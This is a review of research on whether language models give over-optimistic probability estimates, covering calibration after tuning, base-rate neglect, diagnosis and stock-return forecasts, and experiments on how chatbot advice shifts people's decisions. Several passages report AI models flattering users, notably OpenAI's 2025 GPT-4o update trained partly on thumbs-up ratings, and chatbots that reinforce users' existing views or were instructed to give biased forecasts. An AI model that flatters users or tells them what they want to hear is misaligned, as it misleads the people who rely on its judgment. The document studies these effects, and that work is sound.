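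They also asked the models to state, as a percentage, how likely each of a question's four options was to be correct. The average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained ones. Only one option in four is correct, so the average confidence should be 25%. If nearly all the errors were overestimates, the four percentages added up to about 260% before post-training and 340% afterward. The models severely overstated these probabilities, and much of the overstatement was already there in the base models. It isn't optimism, because none of the options was a desirable outcome.

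Calibration error doesn't increase on every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models on identifying what a user's message was asking for. Five models were worse calibrated after tuning and three were better, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose error fell from 17 to 7 points. Finished models have been through several kinds of training, so neither comparison isolates preference tuning.

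### Predictions about real people

Most of these tests concern whether an answer is correct. A more useful test for optimism would have models predict outcomes that people care about and compare the predictions with what happened. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, came close to this. They gave eight base models and their tuned versions ten facts about each of 160,000 people from a 2018 US Census Bureau survey, and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

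In the multiple-choice version, Cruz and colleagues calculated each forecast from the probabilities the model gave to the two answer letters. They scaled these to add up to 100%, which rules out overclaiming. Tuning raised calibration error in six of the eight pairs. Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 7 points to overconfident by 22.

The result changed when Cruz and colleagues asked for a probability as a number, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The base models were now more overconfident than the tuned models, whose confidence was about right on average. The researchers report that tuning generally improved the calibration of these numerical answers. On the income question, however, the error fell in four pairs of models and rose in the other four.

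The results for two of the models also allow a rough estimate of signed error. In the multiple-choice version, Google's tuned Gemma models predicted a high income for everyone and were right 37% of the time, so 37% of the people had a high income. The tuned Gemma 7B had a calibration error of 61 points, which means its average predicted chance of a high income was about 98%. The base model had a calibration error of 24 points, so its average was at most 61%. Post-training therefore raised the signed error from at most +24 points to about +61.

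A shift like this could come from optimism or from a habit of choosing the larger amount of money. The tuned Gemma models were also the worst calibrated in the study, so they may have failed at the task. Cruz and colleagues' data also cover employment and commuting times, so researchers could test for optimism by checking whether tuned models overestimate how many people have jobs and underestimate how many have long commutes.

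Newer models can also underestimate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how likely it was that a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. The evidence supported the claim in half the cases, but several leading models gave average probabilities below 50%. Post-training therefore doesn't raise every probability estimate.

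### Flattery and users' plans

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

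The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

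This is good evidence that training on people's approval can make a model more flattering, although OpenAI changed several things at once and published no probabilities from before and after the changes. Flattery also differs from optimism because a flattering model agrees with the user, whether the user is hopeful or pessimistic. OpenAI reported that the model validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions, so it might have told a pessimistic user that a plan was hopeless.

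Sycophancy can still make a model's forecasts too optimistic on average if most users are hopeful. Suppose 80 of 100 people who ask about their own plans expect success and 20 expect failure, and the model moves its estimate 10 points toward what each person believes. Its average estimate will then be 6 points too high. A benchmark about strangers' plans, with no sign of what the user hopes for, would miss this error.

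A model can move toward a user's opinion without being sycophantic, because the user may know something. To account for this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) attributed the same opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party. The tasks included predicting how a negotiation would end and judging whether an action was moral. The models' probabilities moved further when the opinion was the user's, and this extra movement is better evidence of sycophancy than the total movement.

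But models can also favor their own answers over the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and the models' stated confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer was presented as their own. A chatbot that has just told a user that a plan will work may therefore be too confident when the user asks how sure it is.

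### OptimismBench before and after tuning

Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions and concluded that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. But their score, Skew, is the amount by which a model's probabilities of success and failure add up to more than 100%. Their table therefore shows how that excess changes after post-training, not whether the model becomes more optimistic.

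| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
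| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama say that training shrank the bias in Qwen and amplified optimism in Llama. However, skew in two of the Qwen models was further from zero after training than before. Skew in Llama-3.2-1B moved much closer to zero. Its two probabilities added up to about 107% after training, compared with 66% before, so its answers became more consistent.

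Some of the base models' scores may reflect little of how they judge the scenarios. If a model ignored the question and always answered 33%, its Skew would be −34, almost the same as the base Llama-3.2-1B's. Many of the base models' answers were also unreadable because they weren't in the required format. Cho and Koshiyama could use only 58% to 63% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11% of those from Mistral's base model. The usable answers may not be typical.

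The samples are also small. If each pair were equally likely to move up or down, there would be a 1/32 chance that all five Qwen pairs fell and a 1/16 chance that all four Llama pairs rose. These one-sided figures assume that the researchers predicted the direction in advance, and they double to 1/16 and 1/8 without a prediction. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the pairs are not independent tests.

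Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. They released all the models' answers, so anyone could calculate the midpoints before and after tuning. If Llama's midpoints rose along with its Skew, that would be the first good evidence in this benchmark that post-training adds optimism.

### Does comparing answers cause base rate neglect?

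Li and Rui suggest that the preference loss causes the base rate neglect they found in the Jason test. They argue that the loss doesn't account for base rates because it compares one chosen answer with one rejected answer, however common each kind of answer is. In their account, the reward model learns to rely on features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, and the language model learns to do the same through reinforcement learning.

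Their argument would apply to some kinds of training. Suppose a program learns to tell engineers from lawyers by seeing one of each at a time. It will learn which descriptions fit engineers, but not that lawyers outnumber them 70 to 30.

But a chosen and a rejected answer differ from an engineer and a lawyer because they are two replies to the same question, and the question can include the base rate. In the Jason test, one reply might give a 78% chance that he is a computer scientist and another 96%. The model will learn from the loss to use the base rate if raters choose the reply that uses it properly. If the raters neglect base rates themselves, the model will learn that neglect from their judgment and not from the comparison of two answers.

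Li and Rui didn't test their conjecture, and a later result counts against it. Atwell and colleagues used a version of DPO to train models to prefer answers closer to what Bayes' rule implied from the models' own estimates. This reduced the models' errors in updating, so a loss that compares pairs of answers can improve Bayesian reasoning. A direct test would measure the weight a model gives its prior just before and just after preference tuning. If Li and Rui are right, that weight should fall.

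Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. In their experiments, larger and newer models gave more rational answers about probabilities but more human-like answers about which gambles they preferred. This conjecture is also untested. If it is right, preference tuning may affect what a model recommends more than the probabilities it states.

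### Instruction tuning and other human biases

An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), tested three human biases and found that they grew stronger with tuning. It did not test base rate neglect or optimism bias. One of the three was the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes. In one version of a question, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, both chances were four times as high, so the $3,000 was certain. The score was how much more often the model chose the $3,000 when it was certain.

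The original GPT-3 had a bias score of 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a version also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Belief bias also increased. The rise from 0.24 to 0.67 appears to be an effect of preference tuning, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. In a later comparison with one example in each prompt, the model that had scored 0.67 scored 0.43 and GPT-4 scored 0.20, so the bias didn't keep growing with each new model.

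A low score can also mean that a base model couldn't follow the task format. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.03 on the certainty effect, but 0.31 after the researchers added unrelated examples to demonstrate the format. Its instruction-tuned version scored about the same, 0.29, without examples. In Mistral's case, tuning may have revealed a bias that the model already had, although the other base models' scores stayed low even with examples. The later cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues also suggested that pretraining has the larger influence.

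### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Training on math and programming problems doesn't depend on raters' opinions. In its usual form, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so sounding encouraging doesn't raise the reward. Admitting doubt doesn't raise it either, because a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model calls it certain or a guess. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that this kind of training can therefore worsen calibration even while accuracy improves.

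In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), training an already tuned OLMo 2 model with right-or-wrong rewards raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 16% to 62% and cut its calibration error from 79 to 38 points. If all the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 95% to almost 100%. As with Llama 3 8B, calibration improved because the model got more answers right, not because it became less certain. When the reward also depended on how accurate the model's stated confidence was, the calibration error fell to 9 points.

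Developers can also reward forecasts according to what eventually happened. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a model trained this way became more accurate and gave low probabilities more often. This change would help correct the lean toward "yes" in older models' forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the model also became less optimistic.

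## What do these errors do in medicine and investment?

In the main comparison with clinicians, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually overestimated the probability of disease, which is the opposite of optimism. Its errors were still mostly smaller than the clinicians'. In investment, GPT-4o predicted higher stock returns than past data supported, except when it was given the data as price charts. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

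### How a wrong prevalence changes a diagnosis

In medicine, the base rate of a disease is its prevalence, the share of the relevant group that has it. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 9, or 10. If the prevalence is 1%, a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy people.

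If a model recalls the prevalence as 10% instead, it starts from odds of 1 to 9, updates them to 10 to 9, and reports a 53% chance of disease. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is almost six times too high. An error of this size is plausible, since GPT-4o used a base rate several times too high when judging Adam, the graduate student.

A model that knows the correct prevalence can make almost the same mistake. With a prior weight of 0.5, it takes the square root of the prior odds of 1/99, which is about 1/10, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 10 to get even odds, or 50%. With a prior weight of 0, the answer would be 91%. Looking up the prevalence would correct the first model but not this one, which already knows it.

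These numbers are close to those of real screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes mammograms that detect 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer.

### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on five cases that 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already answered in a survey. GPT-4 estimated the probability of a disease after a positive test and after a negative one in each case, and before the test in four of them. It answered each case 100 times. The table shows median answers beside reference values from medical research.

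| Case | Before test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood flow to the heart) | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
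| Hypothetical disease | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

The last case was a basic statistics question, and GPT-4 solved it. The correct answer and the clinicians' median answer match, respectively, the correct answer and the most common answer to the Harvard problem.

The other four cases described patients. GPT-4 gave 12 median estimates for them, including those after a negative test. Ten were above the reference range and two were within it. All 12 of the clinicians' medians were too high. Disease is an undesirable outcome, so these errors look like pessimism, but they could also be overclaiming, because nobody asked for the probability that the patient was healthy.

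The answers also help show where GPT-4 went wrong. For cardiac ischemia, its base rate of 3% was about right, but its estimate after a positive test was 69%. If we pair the low ends of the two reference ranges, and then the high ends, a positive test should only double or triple the odds. GPT-4 multiplied them by about 72.

Complete base rate neglect would explain that answer, since a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 on its own gives a probability of 67% to 75%. It doesn't explain the answer after a negative test, where a model that ignored the base rate would have given about 28% to 43% and GPT-4 gave 5%. GPT-4 may have treated the test as much more informative than it is. But 5% is also higher than the 3% it gave before the test, and a negative result shouldn't raise the probability of disease.

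For breast cancer, two of GPT-4's errors partly canceled out. Its estimate of the probability before the test was at least three times too high, but after a positive result it raised the odds by a factor of at most 9, when the reference values imply at least 10. Its final estimate was 8%, which is within the correct range, so an evaluation that checked only the final probability would have missed both errors.

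In the urinary case, the question described the patient as having an infection, but the patient had harmless bacteria and no symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this. GPT-4 apparently accepted the description, so its error is weak evidence of how it uses base rates.

GPT-4 mostly didn't amplify the clinicians' errors. Its average error was smaller than theirs in every case before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. Part of its advantage came from consistency, because its 100 answers varied less than the answers from 553 people. Before the urinary test, for example, GPT-4's median was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was 26 points, compared with their 32.

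### Have newer models improved?

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, on the same five cases. Its probability estimates were about as accurate as GPT-4's, except on the cardiac stress test, where they came closer to the reference range. They were not much better overall even though o1-preview was better at diagnosis. On 70 difficult published cases, it named the right diagnosis or a very close one 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4.

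Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. They asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. On average, the models gave a sick patient a higher probability than a healthy one only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

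Llama's calibration error for heart failure was 77 points. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so if nearly all of the error was overestimation, Llama's average estimate was about 88%. When the prompt also gave the patient's sex, the error fell to 1 point. A low calibration error isn't evidence of good judgment, since a model that gave every patient an 11% chance would have no calibration error but couldn't tell patients apart.

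Gao and colleagues also calculated probabilities from how likely the models were to answer "yes" or "no". These were always about 33%. That was too low for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, and three times the actual rate for heart failure. A conventional statistical model trained on the same records was much better calibrated on heart failure and irregular heartbeat.

Newer studies compare more models but mostly score them on categories instead of probabilities. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eleven models and eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three classes of heart risk. Five models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled agreement with the reference answers. But some models, and no clinicians, confused the lowest class with the highest.

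*SUP-MIMIC* (2026) found that nearly all models recognized a larger share of healthy cases than of diseased ones. This could be optimism or correct use of a low base rate. When a disease is rare and the evidence is weak, "healthy" is usually the better answer, so even a good diagnostician will miss some sick patients.

The same problem affects a result in *MoBayes* (2026), where a language model's accuracy fell sharply on rare diseases. *MoBayes* attributes the drop to the model's training text, which mentions common diseases more often. But if two diseases fit the symptoms equally well, anyone who uses base rates will choose the more common one, and so make more mistakes on patients with the rare one.

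A more informative test compares a model's probability with how often similar patients turn out to be ill. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does this for structural heart disease. It calculates the correct probability from patient records, using only combinations of characteristics that at least 100 patients share. Researchers could also measure the prior weight by describing the same patient as coming from two clinics with different disease prevalence, as in the Jason test.

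### Why hard cases don't test the use of prevalence

In October 2026, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which language models play a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and challenge one another's ideas. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

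These are large advantages in naming the right disease, but the journal's hard cases are not a random sample of patients, so they provide little evidence about whether the system uses prevalence properly.

Suppose 1,100 patients have the same unusual symptoms, 1,000 from a common disease and 100 from a rare one. A doctor who always diagnoses the common disease will be right 91% of the time. Now suppose a journal selects instructive cases, publishing 1 of the 1,000 common ones and 10 of the 100 rare ones. A system that always diagnoses the rare disease will be right in 10 of the 11 published cases, or 91%, but in only 9% of the original patients. The journal's selection has reversed the base rate, so a system can score better on the published cases by neglecting how common each disease is in ordinary clinics.

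The hard cases also include no healthy patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, acknowledges that its researchers therefore couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. Such false alarms are the main danger of overestimating how common a disease is.

The typical emergency cases are a better test, because a system that kept diagnosing rare diseases would do badly on them. But MAI-DxO can order medical tests before it answers, and enough strong evidence makes the base rate almost irrelevant. If the results together favor a disease by 10,000 to 1, the probability of disease is 99.0% at a prevalence of 1% and 99.9% at a prevalence of 10%. A wrong estimate of prevalence does more harm earlier, when someone is deciding whether a patient needs the tests.

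One of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that situation. They compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors at several stages of care, using 79 cases from randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. On arrival, when the least information was available, o1 identified the right or a very close diagnosis in 66% of cases, and the doctors in 54% and 48%. This result makes severe neglect of common diseases unlikely, but it doesn't show that o1's probabilities were right, because they scored lists of possible diagnoses.

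### Do models expect stock returns to continue?

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for optimism about returns and for extrapolation, which means expecting recent returns to continue. Both errors are common among investors, and GPT-4o made a similar error to extrapolation in Bini and colleagues' chart experiment.

The test of extrapolation used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each stock to do over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks after seeing their returns for the previous 12 weeks. Chen and colleagues removed the companies' names so that the model couldn't recall what had happened to them.

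Both the people and GPT-4o favored stocks that had recently risen, although the stocks that had done best tended to do slightly worse the following week. The latest week influenced the people's rankings about three times as much as the week before it, and GPT-4o's rankings more than ten times as much. On a combined measure of extrapolation, GPT-4o scored 38 and people scored 12.

GPT-4o therefore amplified extrapolation relative to people in this test, but the comparison favors the people because they could also use news and their knowledge of the companies, while the model had only past returns. Past returns explained 35% of the variation in the model's rankings and 4% of the variation in people's rankings.

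In a second experiment, which didn't depend on a human comparison, Chen and colleagues created artificial monthly returns for the whole stock market. In some series, a good month was usually followed by another good month, while in others it was usually followed by a bad one. A good month should have raised GPT-4o's forecasts in the first kind of series and lowered them in the second, but it raised them by almost the same amount in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o when forecasting from real market returns, so the error isn't limited to one company's models.

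### Are models too optimistic about returns?

To test for optimism, Chen and colleagues picked 50 months between 1926 and 2023 and ten stocks of different sizes in each. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of each stock's monthly returns and asked what return it expected for the next month. They also asked for a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

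In the 485 usable answers, the average forecast was a return of 2.0% a month. The average return in the month that followed was 1.12%, so the forecasts were too high by an average of 0.88 percentage points. Compounded over a year, that is the difference between 27% and 14%. Returns vary so much from month to month that an error of this size could be chance (p = 0.11), but the forecasts were also higher than the average past return in the data, 1.38%, and that gap was statistically significant. An earlier version of the study by Chen and colleagues, with 10,000 forecasts, found a significant difference between the average forecast of 2.2% and the average result of 1.15%.

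The error grew when GPT-4o forecast the average monthly return over the next ten years. Its forecasts averaged 4.11%, compared with a past average of 1.38%. Over ten years, $100 would grow to about $12,600 at the forecast rate and about $520 at the past rate.

Several findings make it doubtful that the model simply expects good things to happen. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts for the next month were negative, so it may have learned that expected returns are normally positive. This can't be the whole explanation, since its higher forecasts were also too high. However, it underestimated the best outcomes, with actual returns exceeding its high estimate 19% of the time instead of 10%.

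The way the data was presented had an even larger effect. GPT-4o's forecasts were above the historical average when it was given the past year as a bar chart of returns, and well below it when it was given a line chart of prices. The forecasts differed by 1.76 percentage points a month, almost three times the gap between the original forecasts and the historical average. People in an earlier study showed the opposite pattern and were more optimistic with price charts.

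A stronger test would be to label the same series once as a company's monthly growth in profits and once as its monthly growth in customer complaints, then check whether the model forecasts higher numbers for profits.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o is more optimistic than people. People were more overconfident in the surveys. Chief financial officers gave ranges that were supposed to contain the stock market's return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it 36% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. However, the executives were forecasting the whole market, while GPT-4o was forecasting single stocks and was given ten years of data.

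Another comparison may overstate GPT-4o's optimism. Over 438 months, the share of its forecasts predicting a market rise exceeded the share predicting a fall by 37 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.5 points in a survey of individual investors. A forecaster who thinks the market has a 60% chance of rising each month should predict a rise every time, so GPT-4o could predict rises often without overestimating their probability.

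### How a ten-point error can reverse a funding decision

Suppose a project costs $1 million and pays $3 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It is worth funding, on average, if its chance of success is above 1/3, the cost divided by the payoff. If the true chance is 30%, the expected result is:

0.30 × $3 million − $1 million = −$100,000

If a model estimates the chance at 40%, the calculation becomes:

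0.40 × $3 million − $1 million = +$200,000

The ten-point excess makes a project that should be rejected look profitable. The result is the same whether the excess comes from optimism, overclaiming or an incorrectly recalled base rate.

For this payoff, a ten-point excess changes the decision only if the true chance is between about 23% and 33%. The same error does more damage when success is rare and pays a lot, as with many start-ups. If the payoff is $20 million, a project is worth funding when its chance of success is above 5%. A model that adds ten points to every estimate will never give one below 10%, so it will approve every proposal, including those with no chance of success.

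If an investor can fund only five projects and picks the five with the highest estimates, adding ten points to every estimate doesn't change which projects are picked. Extrapolation is more harmful in that situation because it changes the ranking. GPT-4o's optimism about stocks in general wouldn't affect which stock it ranked first, but its preference for recent winners would.

Start-up forecasts are easier to check for an error of this size than monthly stock returns. If about 30% of the start-ups succeed, researchers would need roughly 170 companies to detect, with reasonable confidence, forecasts that average ten points too high. They would have to choose the companies before knowing the outcomes, because a list compiled later may leave out failures. For company earnings, they could calculate the signed error from the reported figures.

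## Do people decide better or worse with a model's help?

In several of the larger experiments, people judged more accurately after consulting a language model. They did worse when the model was wrong. In an experiment on share prices, executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts and became less accurate. No experiment appears to have reported how much weight people gave to base rates with and without a model, so the evidence on base rate neglect is indirect.

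### When does advice correct a biased user?

A person who consults a model describes the problem, reads the answer, gives it some weight and then decides. If w is the weight people keep on their own estimate, the result is:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × model's estimate

Suppose a new restaurant has a 30% chance of lasting five years. Its owner thinks the chance is 60%, and she gives the model's estimate as much weight as her own.

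| Model's estimate | Owner's final estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | +10 |
| 30% | 45% | +15 |
| 50% | 55% | +25 |
| 80% | 70% | +40 |

The owner was 30 points too optimistic before she asked the model. Advice from a model that is 20 points too optimistic still reduces her error to 25 points. The advice makes her more optimistic only if the model's estimate is more optimistic than hers.

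The model's estimate may also depend on how the user asks. *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans* (Tai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people were positive about their own futures and that three models matched the emotional tone of the prompts they received. The researchers suggest that this could reinforce unrealistic optimism, but their results concern tone, not users' forecasts.

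People also don't always average. Suppose the owner starts from the correct base rate of 30% and asks the model why her restaurant will succeed. It gives five reasons, and she treats each as evidence that favors success by 1.5 to 1. Together they multiply her odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, which raises her estimate from 30% to 76%. But a model can find five reasons for almost any restaurant to succeed, so the list is hardly evidence, and she should have stayed near 30%.

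### Does a model that agrees with users mislead them?

Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze this mistake mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's current theory, and the user treats them as independent evidence. Each user grows more confident, but users as a group get no closer to the truth, even if they all follow Bayes' rule.

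They tested this on 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess a narrower one, such as "increases by 2". After each guess, the chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, showed another sequence. When the chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to pick, only 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points. When it showed random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points.

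The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would have done better alone. The chatbot was also the participants' only source of new evidence. In ordinary use, a model that agrees with the user may still mention facts that the user hadn't considered.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as updating a probability, forecasting a company's earnings and predicting the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone on some tasks, and on others chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o before deciding. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

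Of the considerations the chatbots raised, 62% supported the user's side, but the chats still moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer rose by 0.12. When the researchers told the chatbot to make users more confident in their leaning, the gap shrank less, but it was no larger than among people who had no help. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the results, 82% expected the chats to push people further apart.

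The gap between groups can shrink while average optimism stays the same. If one group expects an 80% chance of success, another expects 60%, and the truth is 40%, a chat that brings both groups to 70% removes the gap but leaves the average error at 30 points. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the chats helped, though it is an average over several tasks and doesn't separately measure how much weight people gave to base rates.

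### The Behavioural Insights Team's experiment

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, that tested whether a chatbot reduces four common biases. In August 2025, the team randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and the US to four groups. The first group had no chatbot. The second could open one called Pip, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same with a version of Pip that asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

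Each task had two versions, and the size of the bias was the difference between the answers to them:

- **Sunk cost:** People had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. They had already paid the hotel either $300 or a $30 deposit, neither of it refundable. The bias was the extra share who kept the hotel after paying $300.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver chose between a route that made 11% of drivers late for the airport and one that made 15% late. He took the better route and arrived either on time or late. The bias was the extra share who switched to the worse route after he arrived late.
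- **Anchoring:** People said whether the number of US births per day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it. The correct answer is about 9,900.
- **Decoy effect:** People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online one for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which was clearly a worse deal. The bias was the drop in the share who chose the cheap option.

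The table gives the approximate size of each bias, mostly calculated from the published regression results.

| Bias | No chatbot | Optional | Required | Required, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (shift in median estimate) | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

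The required chatbot significantly reduced three of the biases but tripled the decoy effect. Pip could identify the decoy and explain that it pushed people toward the expensive bundle, but then recommended the bundle because it compared well with the decoy. The reflective version had no clear effect on any of the four biases, but it made people more consistent about whether someone may kill one person to save five. The gap between approval of switching a train's track and approval of pushing a man in front of the train fell from 71 points to 56.

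The taxi task comes closest to testing base rate neglect. If the 11% figure comes from 1,000 trips, one more late arrival raises it only to 11.1%, so that route is still the better choice. People who switch give one memorable trip more weight than the record of many others. Requiring people to use the chatbot reduced this error by about two thirds. However, the question stated both rates, and models are much better at using a base rate when someone supplies it.

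The improvement may not last once people stop using the chatbot. At the end, everyone answered new sunk-cost and decoy questions without help, and the groups did not differ significantly.

Uneven dropout also weakens the results. In the group without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those with the required chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful. The Behavioural Insights Team calculated that, in the worst case, the uneven dropout could greatly shrink or reverse some of the effects.

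### Executives and the price of Nvidia shares

A 2025 experiment published in *Harvard Business Review* gives the clearest sign that a model can make its users more optimistic. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes how more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT or talk in small groups, and everyone forecast again.

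The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, while the other group's were more accurate.

The accuracy result depends heavily on how one company's shares moved. If the price had risen more, raising the forecasts by $5.11 might have made them more accurate. The shift in the forecasts is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the later price. But nobody reconsidered their forecast alone, so the $7.31 difference between the groups combines the effects of ChatGPT and of colleagues, who may have been unusually cautious.

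The shift may also have come from extrapolation. Nvidia's price had been rising, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted recent stock returns would continue. An optimistic model would raise forecasts of good outcomes whatever the trend, so a test with a falling share price would help separate optimism from extrapolation.

The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence, but the users may just have copied precise figures from the chatbot. But other evidence suggests that AI advice makes people less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy.

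### Can a biased assistant still help?

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave some forecasters a biased assistant. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast well, starting from base rates. Another used the same model instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Both models are now old.

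On its own, the biased assistant overestimated all six figures, and its forecast for refugees and migrants was almost six times the true number. Yet its users' average error was 28% smaller than the control group's, about the same as the 24% reduction for users of the good assistant.

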